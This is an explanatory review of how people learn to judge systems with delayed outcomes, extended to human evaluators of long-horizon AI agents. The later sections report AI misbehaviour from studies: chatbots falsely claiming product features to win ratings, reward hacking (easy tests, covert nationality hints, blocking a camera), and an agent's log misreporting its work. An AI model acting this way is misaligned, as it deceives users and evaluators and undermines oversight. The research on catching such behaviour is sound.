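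The Systems Thinker, a management newsletter, reports Bakken's preliminary results. People who played the tanker game after the property game earned more in it than people who played only the tanker game. This suggests that they applied something they had learned about the cycle, but they also had more practice with this kind of simulation. A fairer comparison group would have first spent the same time on a game with a different structure. Bakken also found that players who already knew system dynamics, the method behind these models, learned faster and earned more. He suggests that it gave them a language for describing what the two markets had in common.

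According to Hsiao and Richardson, Bakken's 1993 thesis also compared faster and slower market cycles. People performed better with the faster cycles, but there was only marginal evidence that they understood the system better.

Tasks that look alike do not always use the same rules. A chapter from the National Academies describes how Singley and Anderson worked out 107 rules that could reproduce the editing in three text-editing programs, then taught people to use the programs. Some rules applied to every program and others to only one or two. The more of a second program's rules people already knew, the easier they found it to learn. By the same reasoning, a manager who has learned to count everything on order can use that rule in property or shipping, while a rule to keep the total at 24 units applies to only one warehouse.

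Hayes and Broadbent (1988) changed the relations in a simulated conversation. According to Hsiao and Richardson, they used delay to influence how people learned it. People tended towards deliberate, or selective, learning when they saw the effects of their replies promptly, and towards gradual, unselective learning when they saw them late. In one experiment, the selective learners did better on both the original task and another with a similar structure, and could explain more of what they had learned.

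A second experiment had the opposite result. People learned the conversation, then had to generate letters at the same time, and then continued both tasks after the researchers reversed the relations in them. This time the unselective learners did better, though the two groups did not differ detectably in how well they could explain the task. Hsiao and Richardson think the extra task interfered with the deliberate thinking that the selective learners relied on. Explicit understanding may therefore help people adapt to a changed system only if they have attention to spare. However, delay made the original task harder as well as changing how people learned it, so the experiments do not cleanly separate the two ways of learning.

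Changing the goal doesn't change how the system works, so what someone has learned about the system can still apply. Gibson (2000), in *Feedback Delays*, examines how people might learn despite delays, and Gonzalez describes the model of learning behind this work. One part of the model predicts what an action will lead to and is corrected when the result arrives, while the other learns which action to choose for a desired result. Suppose the warehouse manager's target rises from 12 units on the shelf to 20. A manager who has learned how orders affect stock can work out that the total on the shelf and on order should now be 32, which is not possible for someone who has learned only to order 4 when the shelf holds 12.

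Gonzalez reports that the model accounts well for how people learn in dynamic tasks and transfer their knowledge to unfamiliar situations. In *Learning and transfer in dynamic decision environments*, Gibson (2007) compared a two-stage model with a rival, using people's behaviour in an internet bargaining task. Both models predicted some of what people learned, but the two-stage model better predicted their behaviour in a new, related task. These results help explain transfer, but a model can fit people's behaviour well without showing which training would improve it.

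Transfer is least likely when people improve by recognising familiar situations. Jenshou Yang cites experiments with management simulators in which practice clearly improved results but produced very little deeper learning. Yang attributes this to players matching the present situation to one they remember, or reacting to the latest result, instead of reasoning through a mental model as designers expect. Matching works as long as the same situations return. In later experiments that Hsiao and Richardson review, Yang gave people goals that directed them to the relevant parts of the system, and both their control and understanding improved.

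### Forecasters trained for an hour

Few researchers have tracked the effects of training while people waited to learn how real events turned out. One exception is the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Each year, volunteers estimated the chances of 100 to 150 political and economic events, such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

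Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned forecasters to a training course or to no training. The course took less than an hour and taught people to start from comparison classes, combine independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. A comparison class is a set of similar cases that gives a starting estimate. For example, when US analysts judged that Iraq very probably had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, about 26 of the world's 194 countries had them. A forecaster using this comparison class would have started at 13% and then adjusted for the evidence about Iraq.

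Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for every possible outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table gives average scores, with the number of people in brackets.

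| Year and course | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 0.42 (same 152) | 0.38 (113) | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3, with political knowledge added | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4, similar to year 3 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The gain is modest but large for an hour of training, and it did not fade within a season. Trained forecasters were ahead at the start of each tournament and still ahead at the end, about nine months later. They were answering questions the course had not covered.

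This result shows the benefit of a single course lasting for up to nine months. Forecasters who returned the next year stayed in the same group, but the team revised the course each year, so later results can't show how long the benefit of one version lasted. Forecasters also kept practising and could see their scores during the season, which may have helped sustain the benefit. The analysis included only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who reached that number, the two groups were no longer fully comparable.

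Experience without training did much less, and forecasters apparently learned little from one season's real outcomes that they could use in the next. In the second year, untrained returning forecasters scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. In the third year they scored 0.36, and newcomers scored 0.33. The organisers had moved the best 2% of forecasters into a separate group each year, which may have made the returning forecasters look slightly worse, but removing so few people is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

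It is less clear which part of the course worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked the principles they had used for each prediction, and those who cited comparison classes were the most accurate. But they chose which principles to use, so they may have used comparison classes on easier questions. Their predictions were least accurate when they cited a review of past mistakes, probably because people review their mistakes after forecasting badly.

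Learning was also easier for the forecasters than for a manager in one respect, because their predictions did not change the events and they did not have to work out whether an estimate had caused the result. The experiment is good evidence that the benefits of brief training in judgment can last through real delays, but it does not test whether people can learn to control a system that responds slowly to their decisions.

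### Feedback that lowers performance

The forecasting course took only an hour, but a much larger body of evidence on feedback is a reason for caution about trying any sensible help just because it is quick. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 66% of the comparison group, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

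The average effect of 0.41 therefore poorly predicts the effect of any one kind of feedback. If the effects followed a bell curve with a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be about 0.95, more than twice the average. Neither chance variation between samples nor whether the feedback was good or bad news could explain the harmful effects.

Kluger and DeNisi attribute part of the difference to whether feedback draws attention to the task or to the self. Telling the warehouse manager that the calculation left out deliveries due this week draws attention to the task, while ranking managers by cost draws attention to the manager's own standing. When delays are long, the ranking may also reflect decisions made months ago.

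More frequent feedback can also do harm. Georgia Tech's *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making* (2006) describes research by Nicholas Lurie and Jayashankar Swaminathan, who found that managers sometimes make worse decisions when they receive frequent updates on their supply chains. Delay gives them more opportunities to overreact. If an order takes three weeks to arrive, a warehouse manager who checks stock and reorders every day has 20 more chances to correct it before it arrives.

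### How thinly researchers have tested the remedies

Hsiao and Richardson reviewed 33 studies of dynamic decisions done by 1997. The studies contained 60 hypotheses, each linking one factor, such as practice or a type of display, to one kind of result. Researchers had tested these hypotheses only 153 times, or about two and a half times each on average, and many had been tested just once.

In 1980, Mackinnon and Wearing found that, contrary to their expectations, people managed a simulated welfare system better when its parts affected each other. No other study in the review repeated the test. Hsiao and Richardson suggest that some interactions between parts stabilize a system and so make it easier to control, which would matter to anyone designing a training simulation.

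Hsiao and Richardson recommend running more experiments on the same few simulations because researchers used very different tasks. Practice was the best-supported factor because nearly every study that tested it found better results.

Later reviews have filled the gaps unevenly. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, and then Keiser and Arthur, added dozens of studies on debriefing, mostly in work where results come quickly. Soderstrom and Bjork added much evidence on retention and transfer, but mainly for motor skills, word lists and school problems. In *System Dynamics Based Learning Environments*, Qudrat-Ullah calls the evidence that decision aids improve decisions and learning in dynamic tasks "equivocal at best".

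The next table shows how each remedy did on the four tests. The forecasting course appears under decision rules and advice because it taught general rules of judgment. New donors and new forecasting questions count as fresh cases of the same task. "Missing" means a lack of tests, while "no gain" means a test found no clear advantage. A dash marks a test that does not apply.

| Remedy | With the help | Just after it ends | After an interval | On a new task |
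|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural explanation | Mixed | Mixed | No lasting gain in one study | Missing |
| Decision rules and advice | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed; positive for forecasting | Missing |
| Demonstrations | – | Positive | Positive after one day | Missing |
| Cognitive feedback | Mostly positive | Positive with task information | Missing, though related training lasted a year | Missing |
| Displays and decision aids | Mixed | Mixed | No gain in one study | Missing |
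| Repeated practice | Mostly positive | – | Missing | Mixed |
| Slower practice | – | Missing | Positive after one day | Positive at a faster pace |
| Debriefing | – | Positive | No gain in one study | Positive, from one researcher |

The positive results on the right of the table come from narrow tests. The gains from demonstrations and from slower practice were each still present one day later, in the same simulated water plant. The gains from the forecasting course and from training soil judges to ignore moisture lasted for months, but neither group was controlling a system. No remedy has yet been shown to work in a test that combines a long interval, a new task and delayed effects of people's own decisions.

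An organisation can run part of that test itself. It could give an aid to all its warehouse managers, then switch it off for a random half for longer than deliveries take, and compare both groups' orders with what a good rule would recommend. If the managers without the aid order just as well, they have learned something from it. If they do not, the aid may still be worth keeping, but the organisation would need a plan for when it fails.

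## Causal models and simulated consequences for people who judge AI agents

People who judge AI agents often have no good rule to check the work against, as an organisation can have for its warehouse managers' orders. An evaluator is a person whose judgment of an AI system's work helps to train, select or approve that system. In long-horizon agent work, an AI system takes many steps and the full consequences appear much later, so the evaluator has to rate the work without seeing them. If the rating is used to train the agent, a mistaken rating can have effects well beyond the work being rated, because the agent may carry the same habits into later tasks.

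METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a skilled person would need for it. It published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models in this update can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A week's worth of work may therefore reach the evaluator in a day or two.

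Agents manage much less on everyday work inside AI companies than benchmark estimates suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the length OpenAI measured on its own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

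All these figures measure the size of the work, not how long its consequences take to appear. A code change that takes an hour can contain a defect that surfaces months later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers therefore depend most on evaluators' judgment for such tasks, even though evaluators get the least feedback from outcomes there.

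### Two agents with different habits

Suppose an evaluator is choosing between two coding agents. Each week, Agent A ships 10 features with 4 hidden defects, and Agent B ships 8 features with 1. Each defect surfaces 8 weeks later, and repairing it takes the agent as long as building one feature. The table shows what each agent delivers after repairs.

| Week | A, that week | B, that week | A, total | B, total |
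|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 64 |
| 9 | 6 | 7 | 86 | 71 |
| 16 | 6 | 7 | 128 | 120 |
| 24 | 6 | 7 | 176 | 176 |
| 32 | 6 | 7 | 224 | 232 |

Agent A produces more per week for the first eight weeks, and agent B produces more from then on. A's total output stays ahead until week 24, when the two agents are level. An evaluator who compares totals after a three-month trial would still choose A, although B has produced more than A every week for the past month.

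Replacing A after week 8 would also look like a mistake at first. B would have to repair A's defects, so it would deliver only 8 − 4 = 4 features a week until week 16, while A would have delivered 6. The warehouse manager who starts counting goods on order has the same problem.

### What to ask for in week 1

An evaluator with a causal model knows that hidden defects turn into repairs, and can therefore count their cost when the agent creates them:

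value of a week's work = features shipped − defects left × cost of repairing each

This gives 10 − 4 = 6 for A and 8 − 1 = 7 for B in the very first week. To use the formula, the evaluator would ask for several things that a weekly output report leaves out:

- an independent review of a sample of the code, to estimate how many defects it contains
- the share of defects that such reviews usually catch
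- the usual cost of a repair, and how long defects take to surface
- the expected length of the project.

If the review catches only half of the defects and the evaluator does not correct for this, A seems to be worth 10 − 2 = 8 and B 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the evaluator picks the wrong agent. Without a correction, B comes out ahead only if the review catches more than two-thirds of the defects. B's advantage also disappears if a repair takes less than two-thirds of the time needed for a feature. If the project ends before week 24 and nobody will have to repair the remaining defects, A is the better choice.

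An evaluator can therefore use a causal model to decide which facts to look for, but somebody still has to supply those facts. Researchers have tested bringing later consequences into a rating either by simulating them and showing them to the evaluator or by relying on the evaluator's own foresight.

### Rating after a simulated outcome

Many developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this method goes wrong when a rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot can influence. For example, a shopping chatbot can earn a good rating by falsely telling a customer that a television has the feature they want. The customer discovers the error only after buying the television.

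Their method, hindsight simulation, delays the rating until after a simulated outcome:

1. A customer asks the chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
2. The customer buys one of them or buys nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the required feature.
4. The evaluator compares two such conversations, knowing how each turned out, and the preference trains the chatbot.

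During training, a language model also played the customer and the evaluator. Liang and colleagues tested the model against 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and its preference matched the majority's in all ten.

The score for the real benefit to the customer ranges from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

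In the simulated shop, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the average benefit to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested a second pair of chatbots with 200 people, each in one shopping scenario. People rated the chatbot right after deciding what to do. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

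| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The harmful and useful chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so nobody could have used those ratings to tell the two apart. The results are direct evidence that people's ratings of an AI system can change greatly once they know the consequences. They do not show that people learn to anticipate consequences, because each person saw only one scenario. The simulation is an aid, like the screen that projects the warehouse manager's stock, and its effect on later unaided judgments is unknown.

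### How good the simulator has to be

Liang and colleagues also replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the much smaller model they were training. The average benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings. They explain that the simulator can work without access to what the chatbot told the customer, so although it may make mistakes, the chatbot cannot make those mistakes more favorable to itself by changing what it says.

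A simulator's errors can still favour the wrong agent even if no agent causes them. If a simulator wrongly assumed that a repair takes as much work as half a feature, it would predict that in the long run A delivers 8 features a week and B delivers 7.5. Every evaluator who trusted it would choose A, and running more simulations would only make them more confident.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. After 8 simulated weeks A is 16 features ahead, and after 52 weeks B is 28 ahead. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that comes from stopping an otherwise accurate simulation after *N* steps:

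largest error in the comparison = *γ*^(*N* + 1) × range of possible results per step ÷ (1 − *γ*)

Here *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If *γ* is 0.95 a week and weekly results can differ by up to 4 features, the limit is about 50 features if the simulation stops after 8 weeks and about 5 if it stops after a year. The limit covers only the error from leaving out later weeks, not mistakes in the weeks simulated.

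A simulation can also leave out important information from the start. In one of the paper's examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it. The purchase looked like a success because the simulated outcome covered only the product the customer had bought. Showing the evaluator all three products would have revealed that the $770 model also had adjustable racks.

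Each of these shopping decisions has one consequence, which follows directly from the purchase. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that multi-stage processes may need a more elaborate simulation. A software project is one such process, since a defect may interact with code that nobody has written yet.

### Approval based on foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from a different danger. An agent that learns from long-term results may find a way to produce good-looking results that its developers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. It is hardest to catch when the agent spreads it over several steps, each of which looks harmless. Their method removes the agent's incentive to plan such a sequence by changing what each step earns:

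- Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the evaluator's approval of this step

The approval is the evaluator's prediction of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help in the long run, but only if the evaluator can see in advance why they should help. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks.

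| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Very easy tests and poor code | Better code on separate, stricter tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hinted at nationality through their tone | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
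| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box blocks the camera, and both go into the hole | One box goes into the hole |

In the programming task, the agent from ordinary training scored higher on the measured reward than MONA's agent but wrote worse programs. Its tests were correct but covered too little to show that its code was bad. An evaluator who looked only at the measured reward would have preferred the ordinarily trained agent.

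The experiments provide stronger evidence for the short-term reward than for the approval. In the loan task, approval was only a penalty for mentioning nationality. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed this penalty by accident, rewarding such mentions, and the results stayed much the same. The programming and loan tasks had only two steps each, so neither resembles a week of work. Language models or computer programs supplied the approval in all three tasks, so the experiments did not test whether people have the foresight the method needs.

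### Why foresight depends on the evaluator's mental model

The method passes the evaluator's understanding to the agent. An evaluator who knows about hidden defects would approve of B's slower work and subtract the 4 defects from A's. An evaluator who considers only output would give A the higher reward every week, and the agent would learn A's habits. Real repairs in week 9 would not correct this, because the method deliberately excludes later results from the reward for earlier steps. Training on long-term results could, in principle, teach an agent about the defects even if its evaluator never understood them.

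Farquhar and colleagues found that approval does not have to be perfect. When they added random errors to it in the box task, larger errors meant the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but they could still find a planning length that gave good performance without reward hacking. They did not test errors that many people make in the same direction, which are common in judgments about delayed systems. Most of Sterman's beer game players, for example, neglected goods on order, and averaging many evaluators who do this would not remove the mistake.

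Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an evaluator use prediction markets, tournaments or whole research projects to help with the forecast. This can take longer than the agent's work because training can happen afterwards. They also recommend dividing the work into the largest steps that people can still evaluate accurately. The agent could explain why its action is a good idea, but this gives it another way to persuade the evaluator of something false.

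MONA does nothing to stop a single misleading answer, such as a false claim about a television, if the evaluator believes it. Liang and colleagues set out to fix this weakness. Their hindsight simulation protects against such answers, but Farquhar and colleagues object that it can bring back reward hacking over several steps. In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar's group replaced the evaluator's foresight with the results of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The agent again learned to hint at nationality in its summaries, because the hints led the copy to decisions that scored well.

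The disagreement is about whether the agent can more easily manipulate the evaluator's expectations or the outcomes the evaluator sees. For a shopping chatbot, the customer's expectations are easier to manipulate. Outcomes may be easier to manipulate for an agent that can affect its own tests or monitoring. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same task. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm. MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that people cannot foresee.

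### Early indicators

An evaluator can also judge work by an early indicator, something measurable now that stands in for a late outcome. Doctors do this when they judge a treatment by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke. For the two coding agents, the number of defects found in week 1 could stand in for the repairs that begin in week 9.

All of the effect that the agent's work has on the late outcome must pass through the indicator, so a correlation between the indicator and the outcome is not enough. If the indicator meets this requirement, an evaluator who knows its value will not predict the outcome any better by also knowing which agent did the work.

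Suppose that agent C also ships 8 features and leaves 1 defect a week, but its code is so tangled that each repair takes as long as 3 features. The week 1 figures for B and C are identical, although C will deliver only 8 − 3 = 5 features a week in the long run, fewer than A. Part of C's effect comes from the structure of its code, which a count of defects doesn't measure. The evaluator could add a measure of how hard the code is to change, but choosing indicators takes a causal model too, because the evaluator would first have to suspect that this matters.

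An indicator can also be reliable for one agent but not for another. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, immediate ratings were clearly related to the customer's real benefit for the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, but had no significant relation to it for the other chatbot. Someone who had checked the ratings on the first chatbot and then trusted them for the second would have been misled.

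Training an agent on an indicator makes the indicator more likely to fail, because the agent may learn to improve it without improving the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues' programming agent did this by writing easy tests and then passing them. Automatic checks can be too generous even without such training. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. An evaluator can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of training and periodically comparing their results with the indicator. If the indicator keeps improving but those results do not, the indicator has probably stopped tracking the outcome.

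### Causal maps, rubrics and practice on finished work

Organisations could also teach evaluators to anticipate consequences themselves. A causal map would show how an agent's choices lead to later results and how long those results take to appear. A rubric would turn that map into scoring instructions, such as subtracting one point for each defect. For practice, evaluators could rate finished projects without knowing how they turned out, then see the results immediately. The aim would be calibration, or matching their confidence to how often they are right.

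Neither Liang and colleagues nor Farquhar and colleagues tested any of these interventions, so the case for them here is inferred from laboratory tasks in which people judged or controlled other things. Some of those tasks are close to an evaluator's job. For example, task information helped people predict a baseball team's wins, and an hour's training helped people forecast political events. However, the people in those experiments could not influence the cases they judged, whereas an evaluator's ratings can change the agent whose work they judge next.

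The laboratory results support rubrics more than maps alone. In the welfare simulation, students with simple rules did better than those who had learned about feedback loops. But a rubric can become outdated without anyone noticing. If better tools halve the work needed for repairs, A becomes worth 8 features a week and B 7.5, but a rubric that still subtracts a full point for each defect gives B the higher score. An evaluator who also has the map can see which number to change.

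A rubric also fails if evaluators cannot see what they are supposed to rate. Liang and colleagues told their simulated customers to reserve the lowest rating for misleading or incorrect information, among other faults. The customers still gave mostly top marks to the chatbot that left them worst off, because they could not check its claims. Telling evaluators to "consider long-term quality" would probably have the same weakness unless they also received something like the review of defects.

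Evaluators who practise on finished projects get feedback without waiting, but those projects take time to finish. The comparison between A and B takes 24 weeks to settle. At the rate Faisal reports, the length of task that agents can complete would nearly triple in that time, so evaluators would be practising on the work of much weaker agents than the current ones. The relation between defects and repairs may change less than the typical number of defects as agents improve. Practice should therefore include work from several generations of agents, so that evaluators can learn which signs remain reliable.

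A direct test would randomly assign evaluators to receive a causal map, a rubric, practice on finished projects or no help. All of them would rate early work from projects whose results the researchers already knew. The researchers would then withdraw the help and repeat the test with a new agent and a different delay. They would score every rating against the project's eventual result.

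## AI assistance for people who judge AI agents

An evaluator with an hour to judge a week of an agent's work could ask a second AI system for help. The assistant can read every line of code and every step the agent took, which the evaluator has no time to do. It could supply the defect review that would have favoured agent B in week 1. But it can be wrong, and the evaluator may not find out until the outcomes arrive.

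Such an assistant can help in four ways, each similar to a remedy researchers have tested on delayed systems. The table's examples are about agent A, which ships 10 features a week with 4 hidden defects.

| Kind of help | What the evaluator might see | Closest earlier remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | "The payment code fails when two customers pay at once." | Recommendation |
| Debate | One model argues for approving the work and another argues against it, both citing the code | Task information |
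| Summary | One page on what the agent changed and tested | Display |
| Proposed checks and predicted consequences | "Try two payments at once. If one fails, expect repairs in about eight weeks." | Structural explanation |

These comparisons are only approximate. A criticism is like a recommendation in that an evaluator can act on it without understanding the code any better, but the evaluator can also check whether the criticism is true. A debate can show which facts matter most, much as task information shows how much weight to give each cue.

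### Reading an agent's record

Agents usually leave a record of their steps, with summaries along the way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in these records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

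In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed the estimate. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart when the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log.

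The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

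For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team added the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% without it, a difference the team does not consider meaningful. Their averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary record.

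Participants who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary record. What-if tools similarly raised managers' confidence.

The checklist may have raised confidence because it relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. More capable agents do not remove this problem, because *HANSEL* (2026) notes that even highly capable models can give explanations that do not reflect what they did.

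Outside experiments, people probably read less of the record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers who oversaw agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb. It also describes a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on. Many evaluators may read only a summary.

### Proposed checks

Checklists have worked better on court files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people decide whether a file meets each legal requirement for a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant alone did better than unaided people on every requirement, and people working with it generally did better than either. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some.

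The result may have been better because the assistant checked documents that other people had written, while Magentic-UI's checklist repeated the claims of the agent under review. Each legal requirement also gave people something specific to look up in the file. An assistant for evaluators should therefore check the code or the shopping cart itself and show the evaluator where to look.

Checks can also miss the main problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split hard questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. In a small sample, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages. It did not help on three sets of questions about deception. Xu's team suggests that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI was deceiving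 anyone.

None of these checks included a prediction of what would happen later. An assistant could add one, as hindsight simulation does, and ideally explain why, for example, a missing test would lead to repairs in two months. The evaluator could then question each step of the explanation and might remember it when judging the next agent.

### Criticism and verdicts

An assistant that gives its own verdict can improve people's judgments when it is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants recruited online checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and people working without it were right 75.1% of the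 time.

Jain's team then focused on the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was lowest. The assistant judged only 60.5% of them correctly, while unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Different groups, averaging about 72 people, saw different parts of the assistant's work. Those who saw only its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. On sentences the assistant had misjudged, they scored 64.0% and unaided people scored 61.5%, so the quotations did no detectable harm.

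People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The most useful assistant therefore found evidence and left the decision to the person.

This advantage disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same participant pool, unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, now lowered accuracy. Some participants had practiced with the assistant and some without it, so Jain and colleagues cannot show which kind of practice people learned more from.

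Xu's team got a similar result when they showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions the model was unsure about, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points where they were wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions rather than reject bad ones.

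Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* that model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic did better than individual people, but, as Jain and colleagues note, a person working with the critic did not do better than the critic alone. Researchers now have to ask both whether the criticism helps and what the person adds.

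### Debate

A debate gives the evaluator a reason to doubt each side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debates between two models with advice from one. People with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims more accurately after debates than after advice from a single model. When a single adviser argued against mainstream judges' initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. About two-thirds of those beliefs were right, so the adviser was usually arguing for the wrong answer.

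In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.6%. Their accuracy on related subtopics went from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as transfer, but the difference was not significant (p = 1.0), so there is little evidence that people learned something they could use elsewhere.

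Debate made no detectable difference in Jain's fact-checking task, whether the assistant's usual verdict was right or wrong. Participants saw two complete analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, and they may have ignored both. They could also search the web, so the debate gave them little new information.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. The debates helped both human and AI judges. Jain and colleagues conclude from this line of research that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. An evaluator facing a record too long to read is in much the same position as Khan's judges. But Khan's debaters could quote the story, while models debating long-term consequences cannot quote evidence about repairs that have not happened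 yet. Both debaters may argue from the same wrong assumption about how quickly defects surface.

### After the assistant is gone

These experiments mostly measured judgments that people made with help. The clearest tests of what people retain once the help is gone come from mathematics. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a guarded version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. All then took an exam without AI.

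| Practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The guarded tutor avoided most of the harm, but its students learned no more than those without AI, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor also had information from teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hints.

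*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in adults after sessions of about 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three final problems, those who had used the assistant solved 57%, compared with 74% for the others. Part of this gap may come from how participants were selected, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers.

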